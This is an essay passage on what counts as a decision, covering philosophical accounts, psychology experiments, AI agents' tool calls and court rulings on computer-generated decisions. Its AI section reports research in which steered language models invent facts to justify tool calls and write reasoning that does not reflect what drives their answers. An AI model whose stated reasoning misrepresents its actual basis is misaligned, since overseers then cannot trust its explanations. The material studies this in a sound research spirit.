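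Whether Stephanie *knew* about the cancellation mattered much more. When she knew and said yes anyway, the average rating fell to around the middle of the scale, so people still didn't clearly deny that she had made a choice. They may have thought she could still choose what to say to her friend.

In the last experiment, a neurosurgeon has secretly put a chip in a voter's brain. If the voter, Jones, is about to decide against Mayor Smith, the chip will make him vote for Smith. In one version, Jones votes for Smith without any help from the chip. He couldn't have decided otherwise, but when people rated whether he had made a choice, their ratings were near the top of the scale. In the other version, the chip makes him vote for Smith, and people tended to say that he had not made a choice.

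So people seem to care whether someone thinks she has alternatives and whether she reaches her choice in the normal way. Most of the definitions mentioned alternatives, but the experiment couldn't show which kind people had in mind, and few definitions said anything about how the choice has to come about. Someone using only those definitions would have had trouble predicting what people would say about Jones. The evidence would be better if the same people had written the definitions and judged the stories, but the gap between the definitions and the judgments is rather large.

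### Counting decisions about food

People often say that we make more than 200 decisions about food every day, mostly without noticing. The figure comes from a study by Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal (2007), and articles such as *The "Smart Dining Table"* have repeated it. It is a good example of people counting decisions without saying what a decision is.

According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* (2025), Wansink and Sobal first asked 154 people how many decisions they made each day about eating and drinking, and the average answer was 14.4. They then asked how many decisions went into a typical meal, with separate questions about when, what, how much, where and with whom to eat. They multiplied these answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks each person had in a day, and got an average of 226.7. They took the difference,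 212.3, as a sign of how many "mindless" decisions people made.

*The (mis-)measurement of food decisions* (Claassen, Mata and Hertwig, 2025) rejects this conclusion and attributes the difference to the subadditivity effect, people's tendency to give higher estimates when they consider the parts of a question separately. If you ask someone how often she looked at her phone yesterday, and then ask separately about messages, maps, music and the time, the separate answers will probably add up to more than her first answer.

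Multiplying the answers makes this worse. Suppose a woman says that each of the five questions involves two decisions each time she eats or drinks, and that she does so ten times a day. That makes 5 × 2 × 10 = 100 decisions. If she had said three instead of two, the total would have been 150, and she is unlikely to have a firm view about which number is right.

(Wansink later lost his academic position, and journals retracted 18 of his articles. This study isn't one of them, and the critics say that their objection is to its design and concepts and not about misconduct.)

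The subadditivity effect is a good explanation of why the second figure is so high, but correcting for it wouldn't give us the true number of decisions, because the number also depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose a family always eat together at seven in the kitchen. Powell could say that they decide when, where and with whom to eat every evening, because they could change any of these things. On Mele's account they usually decide none of them, because no question arises.

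Claassen, Mata and Hertwig also think that existing theories of decision making offer limited guidance about what to count. They recommend defining food decisions concretely and focusing on those that matter for a person's goals, such as whether someone who wants to lose weight has salad or pasta. This is sensible advice for research on diet, but researchers would still have to say whether someone who orders the salad out of habit has made a decision.

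### What Americans and Indians count as a choice

If people differ about which conditions matter, some of the differences may follow culture. *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences* (Savani, 2010) reports six studies comparing people in the United States and India. Americans reported making significantly more choices in a day than Indians did. Having more options is unlikely to fully explain this, because Americans were also more likely to regard their actions as choices in two studies where the experimenter subtly got everyone to do the same series of things. In another study, people watched a video of a man spending time in his apartment, and Americans saw more choices in his behavior than Indians did.

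Savani attributes this to different models of agency. Roughly, Americans tend to see actions as coming from a person's own preferences, while Indians are more inclined to see them as responses to other people. As this would predict, Indians were more likely to call an action a choice when it involved responding to someone else, but this made no difference for Americans. Even when experimenters presented everyone with only one option, some people thought they had a choice and others didn't, according to *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (2019), which summarises this research.

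The results for important decisions suggest that Americans and Indians differ in more than how freely they apply the same concept of choice. Americans were more likely to describe a real-life decision as a choice when it was important, whereas Indians were less likely to. Two people can agree about what "tall" means but disagree about how tall someone has to be. If Americans and Indians differed only in this way, with Americans being less strict, importance should have pushed both groups in the same direction.

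This evidence is about choices, though, and may not carry over to decisions. A man who takes over his father's shop because the family expects it could say that he decided to do it but that it wasn't really his choice. Savani's participants might have agreed about which events were decisions if he had asked.

### Bergstra's circle

Bergstra thinks any definition of a decision faces a deeper problem. He compares it to defining an inhabitant of a country. To say what an inhabitant is, we need to know what a country is, but to understand a country as a social structure, we already need the idea of an inhabitant. Similarly, only something able to decide can make a decision, so to define a decision we need to know which things can decide. But to know that, we already need to know what a decision is.

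Bergstra writes C_A for the class of decisions that an agent A has the power to take. This class changes over time. Someone who decides to buy an expensive house, and then buys it, will have less money and perhaps a large debt, so she loses the power to take many other decisions. A can take a decision *d* only if *d* belongs to C_A, but we can't say what belongs to C_A without already knowing what counts as a decision. Bergstra doesn't see how to remove this circularity. His own definition doesn't restrict what sort of thing can decide, and he leaves it to others to find a better one.

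Many of the other definitions are circular on a smaller scale. Howard defines a decision as a kind of choice, and some participants in Shepard and O'Grady's experiment defined making a choice as making a decision. Bergstra avoids the circularity by treating choice as too basic to define.

Circles like these are often harmless. "Buyer" and "seller" are defined in terms of each other, but children learn both words by watching people in shops. Bergstra's circle would be a serious problem if we had no independent way of recognising something that can decide, but in Ruth's case we have one. We know that she can wonder what to do, form intentions and act on them. Someone might doubt that she decided on Thursday, but not because she might be incapable of making decisions.

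This circularity explains why a definition of "decision" might be useless to someone who didn't already have the concept. It doesn't explain why people who have the concept disagree about the driver, since everyone agrees that drivers can decide things. The circularity matters more for the committee and the program, where part of the question is whether there is anything in them that could decide.

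### Looking for a decision in oneself

Another possible reason people can't define a decision is that they never observe one clearly through introspection. Ruth can describe the kitchen of the larger flat in detail, but if someone asks what it was like to decide on the flat, she may only be able to say that she was undecided and then had made up her mind.

This may be why Holton and Strawson gave different reports of what they found when they introspected. It is a much weaker explanation of why people can't *define* a decision, because people can define many things they can't observe in themselves, such as digestion, and struggle to define some things they notice easily, such as pain.

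Introspection doesn't seem to be the main problem, because decisions that people make together seem harder to define than individual ones, even though the people involved can observe each other making them. The executives at General Motors could all see and hear one another, and they still couldn't always tell when they had decided.

### Games, birds and odd numbers

There may be no special reason why "decision" is hard to define, since most everyday words are. In the *Confessions*, written around 400, Augustine says he knows what time is until someone asks him to explain it. Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses this remark in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he also asks what all games have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall doesn't win or lose. Many involve skill, but some depend on luck. Wittgenstein concludes that games resemble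 each other as family members do. One may have her aunt's nose and another his grandfather's walk, but there needn't be any feature that they all share.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to classify a robin as a bird. With Carolyn Mervis, she found that the best examples tend to share the most features with other members of the category. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978) found that people disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether a pumpkin is a fruit, and often changed their own answers when asked again a month later.

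On this account, Ruth's choice of a flat is a typical decision, as a robin is a typical bird. It has all the usual features, so everyone calls it a decision. The driver's lane change is more like a penguin, which is an atypical bird, or perhaps a bat, which only resembles one. People learn the concept from clear examples and extend it to whatever seems similar enough. They don't need a definition to do this, so there is no reason to expect them to have one.

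Research on prototypes fits well with the idea that several conditions usually occur together in decisions. Those conditions are the features that clear examples share, and the research explains why people never needed to turn them into a rule. But we can't infer that deciding has no definition just because some decisions are better examples than others. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman (1983) showed that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know the exact definition of "odd number".

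It can still be useful to define a decision. Wittgenstein thought that we can draw a sharp boundary around a concept for a particular purpose, even if it had none before. Howard's definition is reasonable for telling a client when it becomes too late to back out, and Powell's is reasonable for finding things to improve in a warehouse. But neither correctly describes what Ruth's friends are asking when they ask if she has decided.

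### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could write sixteen versions of a short story about a woman buying a train ticket, one for each way that alternatives, deliberation, commitment and awareness can be present or absent. Each participant would first define a decision, then read several versions and say whether the woman made a decision in each. A month later, they would answer again.

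If the main problem is that some of the four conditions can be present without the others, people should agree about the versions with all four conditions or none, and disagree most about the ones in between. Each person should also be fairly consistent. One person might care mostly about commitment and another about awareness, and the researchers should be able to predict each person's later answers from her earlier ones. If her later answers are hard to predict and she changes her mind about the same story after a month, the concept is probably vague even for a single person, as the concept of fruit seems to be when people are asked about pumpkins.

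To test for ambiguity, the researchers could ask some people only whether the woman "decided", and ask others a more specific question, either whether there was a moment when she made up her mind or whether there was something she had decided on. If ambiguity causes the disagreement, most of it should disappear among people answering the same specific question.

To examine Bergstra's circle, researchers could tell people the same story about an adult, a toddler, a dog or a committee. If people agree about whether the adult decided but disagree about the others, they are probably more unsure about who can decide than about what deciding is.

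Testing whether the problem is introspection would require a different experiment, in which people make decisions themselves. *Enhanced Choice Experiments* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) proposes studying the period before a final choice by giving people an incentive to make choices during it. For example, participants choosing a holiday could keep their current favourite marked on a screen, knowing that the task might end at any moment and that they would get whatever was marked. Afterwards, half of them would see a recording of how their favourite had changed. If people struggle to define decisions because they can't observe their own, those who saw the recording should agree more closely than the others about what a decision is and when they made theirs.

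The researchers would also need to include other words, such as "promise", "game" and "odd number". If people find "decision" no harder to define than "promise", and disagree no more about the borderline cases, there may be little to explain about decisions in particular.

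## Whether artificial agents make decisions

A traveller asks an AI agent, a program built around a language model, what a hotel room at 12,000 yen a night costs in pounds. The agent can answer from memory, search the web or call a currency converter, and it calls the converter. Mele would count this as a decision only if the program has intentions, while Powell would count it either way.

People who ask whether the program decided may want to know whether it *selected* the converter from several tools. They may want to know whether it *settled* on a course and did not reopen the question while it acted. Or they may want to know whether it is *answerable* for the result, as an employee would be if she quoted the wrong price. People can easily confuse these questions. If a newspaper reports that an algorithm decided to refuse someone a loan, it may only have evidence that the algorithm selected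 a refusal, but readers could conclude that the algorithm is to blame.

### A thermostat, a chess program and an AI agent

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 18 degrees and off when it rises above 20. A chess program searches millions of possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies well. An AI agent receives a request along with descriptions of its tools, and produces an ordinary answer or a tool call, which other software carries out.

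Decision theory can describe all three as choosing among options. We can list "heat" and "don't heat" as the thermostat's options, assign the highest utility to 19 degrees, and work out that it usually does the rational thing. But a system needs so little to fit this description that people who disagree about whether machines decide can't be disagreeing about whether machines fit it.

On the passive view, deciding requires some deliberation that ends in an intention. A thermostat doesn't deliberate, because it has one reading and nothing to weigh against it. A chess program's search looks much like deliberation, and it comes to an end, but it isn't clear that the program acquires an intention. Ruth didn't reopen the question of where to live every time she thought of the train, whereas the program searches again after each of its opponent's moves. Its best line may include pushing a pawn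 next turn, but when that turn comes, it will play a different move if that move scores even slightly higher.

On the action view, a program decides only if it forms an intention in order to settle an open question. Shepherd's best argument that Ruth controls her decision was that she can stop deliberating at will. Many chess programs can do something similar with a few lines of code. They search longer when their preferred move keeps changing and stop sooner when it doesn't. So either control over stopping is less significant than it seemed, or it only counts when the agent stops because it intends to decide, in which case we still have to ask whether the program intends anything.

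On the construct view, what happens inside a machine hardly matters to whether it makes decisions. Chess commentators say that a program decided to give up a knight. An AI agent's log lists each tool it called and when, which is often a better record than a committee leaves.

### Choosing without deciding

Bergstra (2012), in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, argues that software agents choose without deciding. He thinks engineers can use all the work of his colleague Frans Groen, who worked on sensors for machines such as self-driving cars, without any machine taking a decision.

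Bergstra calls working out what to do next "action determination". People do it constantly. When a traffic light turns red, a driver has to determine whether to brake hard, brake gently or carry on, and a customer nobody is serving has to determine whether to keep waiting. Bergstra doesn't count either as a decision.

In his view, someone who takes a decision has a specified role, explicit intentions, and an explicit expectation of how the decision will help to fulfil them. Taking the decision produces a tangible piece of information, such as a signed contract for a car. Other people act on it because of the role of the person who produced it.

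A software agent could decide in this sense only if it kept track of its intentions and expectations and consulted a store of earlier decisions before acting. Designers could build such an agent, but Bergstra points out that software can behave intelligently without any of this. The agent would also need a role that made its decisions matter to others, and he finds it hard to imagine an artificial agent with that kind of authority unless it impersonates a human. He concludes that deciding would be an advanced feature for software, "though not an inaccessible feature".

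Bergstra admits that his position depends on a "sufficiently exotic definition" of taking a decision. On this definition animals never decide, and if Ruth took a decision at all, she took it on Friday, when she wrote to the agent. So his argument doesn't show that software can't do what Ruth did on Thursday evening. It is useful mainly because he names conditions that an observer can check, which the table adds to those from the four accounts.

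| Condition | Who requires it | Thermostat | Chess program | AI agent choosing a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one of several options | Decision theory | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Weighs options or reasons before selecting | Passive and action views | Fails | Meets | Unclear |
| Stays settled on a course until it acts | Passive and action views | Fails | Mostly fails | Unclear |
| Forms an intention in order to settle an open question | Action view | Fails | Probably fails | Unclear |
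| People pick out a decision when they explain or record what it did | Construct view | Seldom meets | Meets | Meets |
| Keeps a record of what it chose, why, and what it expects | Bergstra | Fails | Mostly fails | Depends on the design |
| Has a role that gives its choices weight for others | Bergstra | Fails | Fails | Depends on its permissions |

### Agents with plans and permissions

Suppose a firm has an AI agent buy its office furniture and lets it spend up to £5,000 without approval. On Monday the agent writes in its plan file: "Order 40 chairs from supplier B, because A can't deliver before May. Expect delivery on 28 April." On Tuesday it places the order. The payment system releases the money, and the warehouse staff clear a space.

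This agent seems to meet Bergstra's conditions. The plan is a piece of information that states a purpose and an expectation, and the agent consults it before acting. The warehouse staff act on the plan because the firm has given the account authority, even though they know a program wrote it. *Decision Taking as a Service* (Bergstra, 2011) had already argued that an organisation can prepare a decision itself and have another party take it. If that party can be a consultant, it isn't obvious that it must be human.

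The manager who set the spending limit never considered supplier B, so if anyone or anything settled on it, the agent did. One could object that the authority belongs to the manager, and that the agent has no more authority than a vending machine. But the manager's role explains only why the payment went through, not why these chairs were ordered.

A more serious worry is that a sentence in a file isn't an intention. Whether it works like one depends on its effects. Ruth's intention to take the larger flat stopped her comparing flats, and she would have started again only for something fairly important, such as news of damp. The plan works in a similar way if the agent orders from B on Tuesday without repeating the whole comparison, but looks again if B has doubled its price. If the agent ignores the file and works everything out afresh, the plan isn't working as an intention.

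An experimenter could test this by changing "B" to "C" in the file on Monday night. If the agent then ordered from C and explained why C was the best supplier, the file would be controlling what it did. This would resemble the choice blindness experiments, in which people defended choosing faces they had rejected. People sometimes notice the switch, but an agent could not if the file were its only record of Monday.

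### Taking the verb literally

Bergstra reserves the word "decision" for something rare. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher of science Carrie Figdor accepts a much wider use of psychological verbs. Biologists write that plants, bacteria, fruit flies and single neurons decide, prefer or anticipate things. Figdor thinks these sentences are literal, and that "decide" means the same in them as it does when we talk about people. Other philosophers have called such sentences nonsense, read them as metaphors, or given the verbs a special technical meaning.

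Figdor's argument relies on how scientists extend their models. Fruit flies choosing between two strengths of an odour take longer when the strengths are close, and an accumulator model developed for human choices also fits their behaviour. She argues that if the model describes what people do when they decide, and flies do the same thing, there is no good reason to say that people decide while flies only "decide". She thinks we would say this only if we assumed that the human case sets the standard.

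The same mathematics fits many things, including some that don't decide anything. For example, the money of a gambler who plays until she has doubled it or lost it all is also a running total that stops when it reaches a bound. Figdor can reply that scientists look beyond the equation to what the total represents and what it does when it reaches the bound. But then Figdor's argument extends to AI agents only if researchers find that the quantities inside them represent something similar, and her own examples are mostly living things. Her argument also gives more support to saying that an agent selected something than to saying that it settled on a course, since a fly's choice between odours is over in seconds.

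Daniel Dennett argues that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. Nobody could predict a good chess program's next move by tracing its circuits, but we can often predict it by assuming that the program wants to win and working out which move would help. Dennett mentions a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The program contained no such rule, but its play followed that pattern.

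This is a good reason to doubt Bergstra's demand for *explicit* intentions. Many human intentions aren't written down anywhere either. But Dennett's method is better at identifying what a system is trying to do than when it settled on doing it. We can predict that the program will take the bishop without knowing whether anything in it had fixed that choice before the move appeared on the screen.

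### Counting a bet as a decision

Researchers who run experiments on AI agents have to choose what counts as a decision, whether or not philosophers agree on a definition. *How Do Artificial Agents Make Decisions in Light of Visual Data?* (Loza and Monadjemi, 2026) treats tool calls as decisions.

In the first study, four models received charts showing the chance of winning a lottery and reported the probability. GPT-4o was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Granite3.2-Vision was the least accurate, at 0.203. The second study used only GPT-4o, which received a chart and a price between $10 and $100 for a chance to win $100. It had one tool for betting and another for not betting. With an 80% chance of winning and a price of $60, the expected gain is 0.8 × $100 − $60 = $20, so the rational choice is to bet. By this standard, 80% of GPT-4o's choices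 were rational, 13% were risk-averse and 7% were risk-seeking.

Doing well at reporting probabilities, a cognitive decision, didn't guarantee doing well at placing bets, a practical one. The models were most accurate with pie and bar charts, but GPT-4o's bets with these charts became less rational when the expected return was high, which surprised the researchers.

The label "risk-averse" may also be misleading. In the first study, GPT-4o underestimated the chances by 5.6 percentage points on average. Suppose the true chance is 65% and the price is $60, so betting has an expected gain of $5. If GPT-4o takes the chance to be 59%, betting has an expected loss of $1, and even an agent with no dislike of risk would refuse. Loza and Monadjemi would count this refusal as risk-averse. Because the estimates and the bets came from separate studies, we can't tell how many refusals resulted from underestimating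 the chance.

The definition works well enough for comparing charts, but it measures only selection. The instructions told GPT-4o that it must select an action, so it could not remain undecided, and nothing happened after the call that could show whether the choice was settled.

### Reading the choice in advance

Researchers have to look inside a language model to detect settling. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, as it does so. Researchers can record these activations and train a probe, a simple statistical predictor, to predict from them what the model will do.

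In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the model Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched off. When this model calls a tool, it first produces a special marker, so its choice is visible at once. The team built 500 pairs of programming requests that differed in a single verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" some code and replied in ordinary text when asked to "discuss" the same code. The team had kept only pairs in which the verb made this difference.

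They then averaged the difference in activations between the two requests in each of 300 pairs. In the other 200 pairs, the model always called the tool when they added this difference to the "discuss" requests and never called it when they subtracted the difference from the "write" requests. The same adjustment worked less reliably in long simulated customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the difference stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced calls in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

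So whether this model calls a tool depends a good deal on something like a switch, which experimenters can operate from outside. The switch was on by default. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with neutral requests, and verbs like "discuss" lowered it to 0.004. Gong and colleagues traced the default mainly to the instructions about how to format a call. The model is therefore like the man who unlocks his office door from habit, and on the action view its usual tool calls probably wouldn't count as decisions.

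Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can ask whether the choice comes before the reasoning or after it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, using the models' activations just before the first word of reasoning. The probes achieved an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of test questions. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random case where the model calls a tool higher than a random case where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

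A person could often make the same prediction without looking inside the model, so the result may not mean that the models decided before they started reasoning. If a user asks for the weather and the only tool sets an alarm, the model probably won't call it. One of the test sets mixed simple requests that the tools could meet with requests they couldn't, and the other included cases with no tools at all. A fair comparison would use a predictor that sees only the text of the request, but Esakkiraja and colleagues don't include one in their main results.

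Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, made this comparison for a different choice. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and had to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicting the choice from its activations scored 0.664, while a predictor given only the text scored 0.631. The activations therefore carried little early information about the choice beyond what was in the conversation. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to choose without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997.

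The timing may also depend on the kind of mistake. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) looked for signs that a model was about to call a tool needlessly or leave out a call it should have made. For needless calls, the detector's score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.083 at the end of the prompt to 0.676 at the end of the reasoning in Qwen3-4B, one of the models Esakkiraja and colleagues used. For omitted calls, scores were already high at the end of the prompt, between 0.81 and 0.93 across the Qwen3 models.

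How early a model's answer can be predicted also varies for questions with right answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easier questions, which mostly needed recall, a probe could predict the final answer long before someone reading the reasoning could. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's and reader's predictions improved at more similar rates. Their measure of the mismatch, which is 0 when the rates are equal, was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones.

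### Leaning and being settled

Even a very accurate early prediction doesn't prove that the model had settled on its answer. A good probe could have used the rats' early leanings to predict which way they would turn, but the rats hadn't settled on a direction while further clicks could still sway them. The equivalent test for a language model is to change its reasoning and see whether its answer changes.

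Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five fairly small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Probes of the models' internal activity could usually predict the answer before the reasoning began, though they did worse on logic problems, where written reasoning helped the models most. Cox and colleagues then took questions the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed. Many more changed when they instead substituted reasoning that contained a mistake and pointed to the opposite answer. With this flawed reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers to questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism.

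So on those questions, the models didn't need their reasoning to reach an answer, but they weren't committed to the answer either. They were a little like someone who knows where she wants to eat until a friend argues for somewhere else. It's doubtful that any deliberation had ended here, as the passive view would require. (A critic could say that a person who sees what she takes to be her own reasoning has unusually good grounds to trust it.)

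Mendi and Bent found that Qwen3-8B spoke much less often when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it interrupted on 23.2% of the occasions when it should have stayed silent, compared with 98.9% without, but it missed 57.9% of its chances to say something useful, compared with 2.6%. It is harder to say how much the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the reasoning short changed many choices, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler changed even more, so some of the effect came from disturbing the format. After allowing for this, they found that the content had a modest but reliable influence.

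Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed models' activations towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the test set and the direction. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play songs. With its activations pushed towards a tool call, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so.

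On one test set, two other language models judged the reasoning in cases where the push had produced a tool call, and agreed on 58 of them. In 53 of these, the model had supported the call by inventing facts or things the user wanted. This doesn't show that the choice came first and the reasoning merely justified it, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept up the push while the model was reasoning, as well as before. The early state alone might not have been enough. Similarly, if someone kept whispering "the larger flat" to Ruth for three weeks, her choosing it wouldn't prove that she had decided on the first day.

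### Recognising an earlier intention

Ruth could tell a friend on Friday morning what she had decided the night before. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested Claude models for a very modest version of this ability. He asked them for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but inserted an unrelated word as their answer, such as "bread" after a sentence about a painting. When he asked whether they had meant to say that word, they usually said it was an accident.

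The model might have rejected "bread" only because the word had nothing to do with paintings. So Lindsey ran the test again with the same text, but first inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the answer. The model then more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Since the text hadn't changed, the model must have been using some internal trace of what it had been about to say.

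This is weak evidence for intentions like Ruth's, because being about to say a word isn't much like being settled on a course of action. The trace was also easy to forge, and the ability was unreliable. In a related experiment, when Lindsey planted a concept in Claude Opus 4.1, the model noticed only about a fifth of the time.

A model's account of its reasons may be even less trustworthy. Mendi and Bent found little correspondence between the reasons Qwen3-8B gave for speaking and its activations from before it began to reason. They suggest that the model put its reasons together as it reasoned. People may do the same if Dennett is right that we only become aware of our decisions as they arrive.

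### Credit and blame

In the volume edited by Feltz and colleagues, Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall report asking students about robots that look, talk and act just like humans. In one scene, a robot called Ryan holds two boxes of cereal in a supermarket, puts back the Rice Crispies and takes the Corn Flakes. The students rated eight statements about free will, including ones about whether the robots could make choices and could have done otherwise.

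In the first experiment, with 324 students, robots got lower ratings than humans who did the same things. The robots' average ratings were near the middle of the scale, so the students seem to have been more unsure than opposed. It made no difference whether the students read that the robots learned from experience or had everything programmed in from the start. This is surprising, since people often say that machines can't choose because they only follow their programming.

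In the second experiment, some of the 278 students read that the robots had conscious experiences, and others read that the robots only appeared to. Those who read that the robots were conscious credited them with slightly more free will, a difference that only just reached statistical significance, but did not hold them more morally responsible. Joshua Shepherd had earlier found that people blamed a robot more for stealing a wallet, and praised it more for returning one, if they read that it was conscious. The results may differ because Shepherd's robot did something specific that people could blame or praise it for, while the second experiment described the robots only in general terms.

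Neither experiment measured whether people think Ryan *decided* on the Corn Flakes. The scale combines making choices with having free will, and someone could easily think that Ryan made a choice but lacks free will. A better test would have participants judge only whether Ryan decided, and would vary whether he hesitated in the aisle or took the same box he takes every week.

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall think that consciousness matters because a free agent has to care about what it chooses. If nothing can please or disappoint a robot, nothing is at stake for it in a choice between cereals, however cleverly it compares them. Caring seems more convincing as a condition for blame than for deciding, since a man who doesn't care which car park he uses can still decide on one.

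In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit distinguish being an agent from being responsible. They count even a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright as an agent, because it represents how things are, has a goal, and acts on both. They think an agent can be held responsible only if it also faces a choice that matters morally, can judge what is good or bad about its options, and has enough control to act on that judgement. An AI agent that orders furniture for a firm might meet the first of these conditions if one of its suppliers used forced labour. It can also write a paragraph on why forced labour is wrong. The firm could find out by experiment whether that paragraph would affect which chairs the agent orders.

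On Bergstra's account, deciding is harder to separate from being responsible. He says in *Decision Taking as a Service* that when a higher body ratifies a decision, primary responsibility stays with whoever took it. If the furniture agent takes the decision and the manager only ratifies it, the agent would be primarily responsible, which few people would accept. It seems better to say that the agent selected supplier B, and perhaps that it stayed settled on B until it placed the order, without holding it responsible for the chairs, which supplier B will bill to the firm even if they are the wrong ones.

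## How courts have ruled on decisions made by machines

Some laws apply only if there was a "decision", so judges have to say whether there was one. Two courts have reached opposite answers about something a computer produced. An Australian court held that a computer-generated official letter did not record a decision, because no official had reached the conclusion in it. The EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score could be a decision, even though the company that calculated it left others to decide whether to lend.

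### A letter the sender hadn't read

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, of which about $821,000 was tax and the rest was interest for paying late. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, which the law allows if the Commissioner of Taxation is satisfied that certain conditions hold. The request went to an official named Ian Celantano.

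According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich and Celantano then spoke on the phone. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he could pay by February, it would "all be over and done with". Celantano wrote in his note that he wanted Pintarich to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich asked for something in writing to take to his bank.

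Celantano keyed some details into one of hundreds of computer templates, and the system generated a letter and sent it from another location without him reading it first. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter.

The bank lent Pintarich the money based on the letter, and he paid on time. The office then told him he still owed most of the interest. In 2016 the office agreed to cancel part of that interest. Pintarich argued that it had no power to make this new decision, because it had already decided in 2014 to accept the lump sum and cancel the rest.

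### Why the majority found no decision

All three appeal judges thought the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but Pintarich lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion". Celantano had not reached any conclusion about the interest, even if the letter might look like a manifestation of one. He hadn't worked out whether the legal conditions for cancelling the interest were met, and he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. He had concluded only that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay.

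The two judges took their test from a case about a refugee tribunal. A member of the tribunal had signed his decision and handed it to the registry, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments. Everyone accepted that the member had made up his mind, but they disputed whether he had done enough to make his conclusion final. Pintarich's case was different because the outward act had no conclusion behind it.

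By this test, Ruth's decision wasn't complete until she wrote to the agent on Friday. Suppose she had picked the wrong template and sent him an email accepting the small flat. The majority would presumably say that she hadn't decided on the small flat, and most people would agree. But if the agent had already turned other tenants away, he could reasonably complain too.

Under the majority's test, someone must actually consider a taxpayer's case before the office gives up public money. A mistake with a template can't end the office's power to decide, or cost the public more than $300,000. But Pintarich had borrowed money because of the letter, and he couldn't hold the office to it. The two judges accepted that people might see this as unfair and might trust official letters less. They thought such cases would be rare, partly because an agency would usually need evidence that its letter didn't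 reflect a real conclusion.

The test could have worse effects where no official is involved. If a computer refused someone a benefit and nobody looked at the case, there would be no human mental process and so, by this test, no decision. A claimant entitled to challenge only "decisions" might then have nothing to challenge. The majority weren't ruling on a case like this, and they accepted that their test might not apply to every issue.

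They discussed one case where it hadn't applied. Two organisers wanted to hold a polo tournament on the same Australian beach on the same day, and the council gave one of them a permit. The court held that the council had thereby decided to refuse the other, even if nobody on the council had considered refusing. A decision theorist could say the same, since the council took one of two incompatible options. That court had to determine whether the disappointed organiser could ask for a review.

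### Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr thought there had been a decision, although not the one Celantano meant to make. He pointed out that a court order is a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended, which is why courts have a procedure for correcting slips. He saw no difference between Celantano's template and a dictated letter that an official signs without checking, even though it contains a mistake.

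Kerr would ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Not every official-looking letter would pass this test. Someone who received a tax demand from a dog catcher could safely ignore it. But Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, and dealing with Pintarich's request was his job.

He accepted that making a decision usually involves reaching a conclusion first. But he thought this was rapidly becoming "an artefact of the past", because government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. For the same reason, he doubted that cases like Pintarich's would stay rare.

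Kerr's test protects people who rely on what an agency tells them, but it makes the agency bear the consequences of its own mistakes. Those consequences may be less serious than they seem, because an agency can sometimes treat a badly flawed decision as invalid and make it again. The tax office chose not to argue that it could do so here. Pintarich's lawyers tried to add arguments from contract and estoppel (a rule that can stop someone going back on what they led another person to rely on), but the court found that they had raised these too late. The case therefore depended on the word "decision" partly because neither side had raised its other arguments in time.

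### A score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

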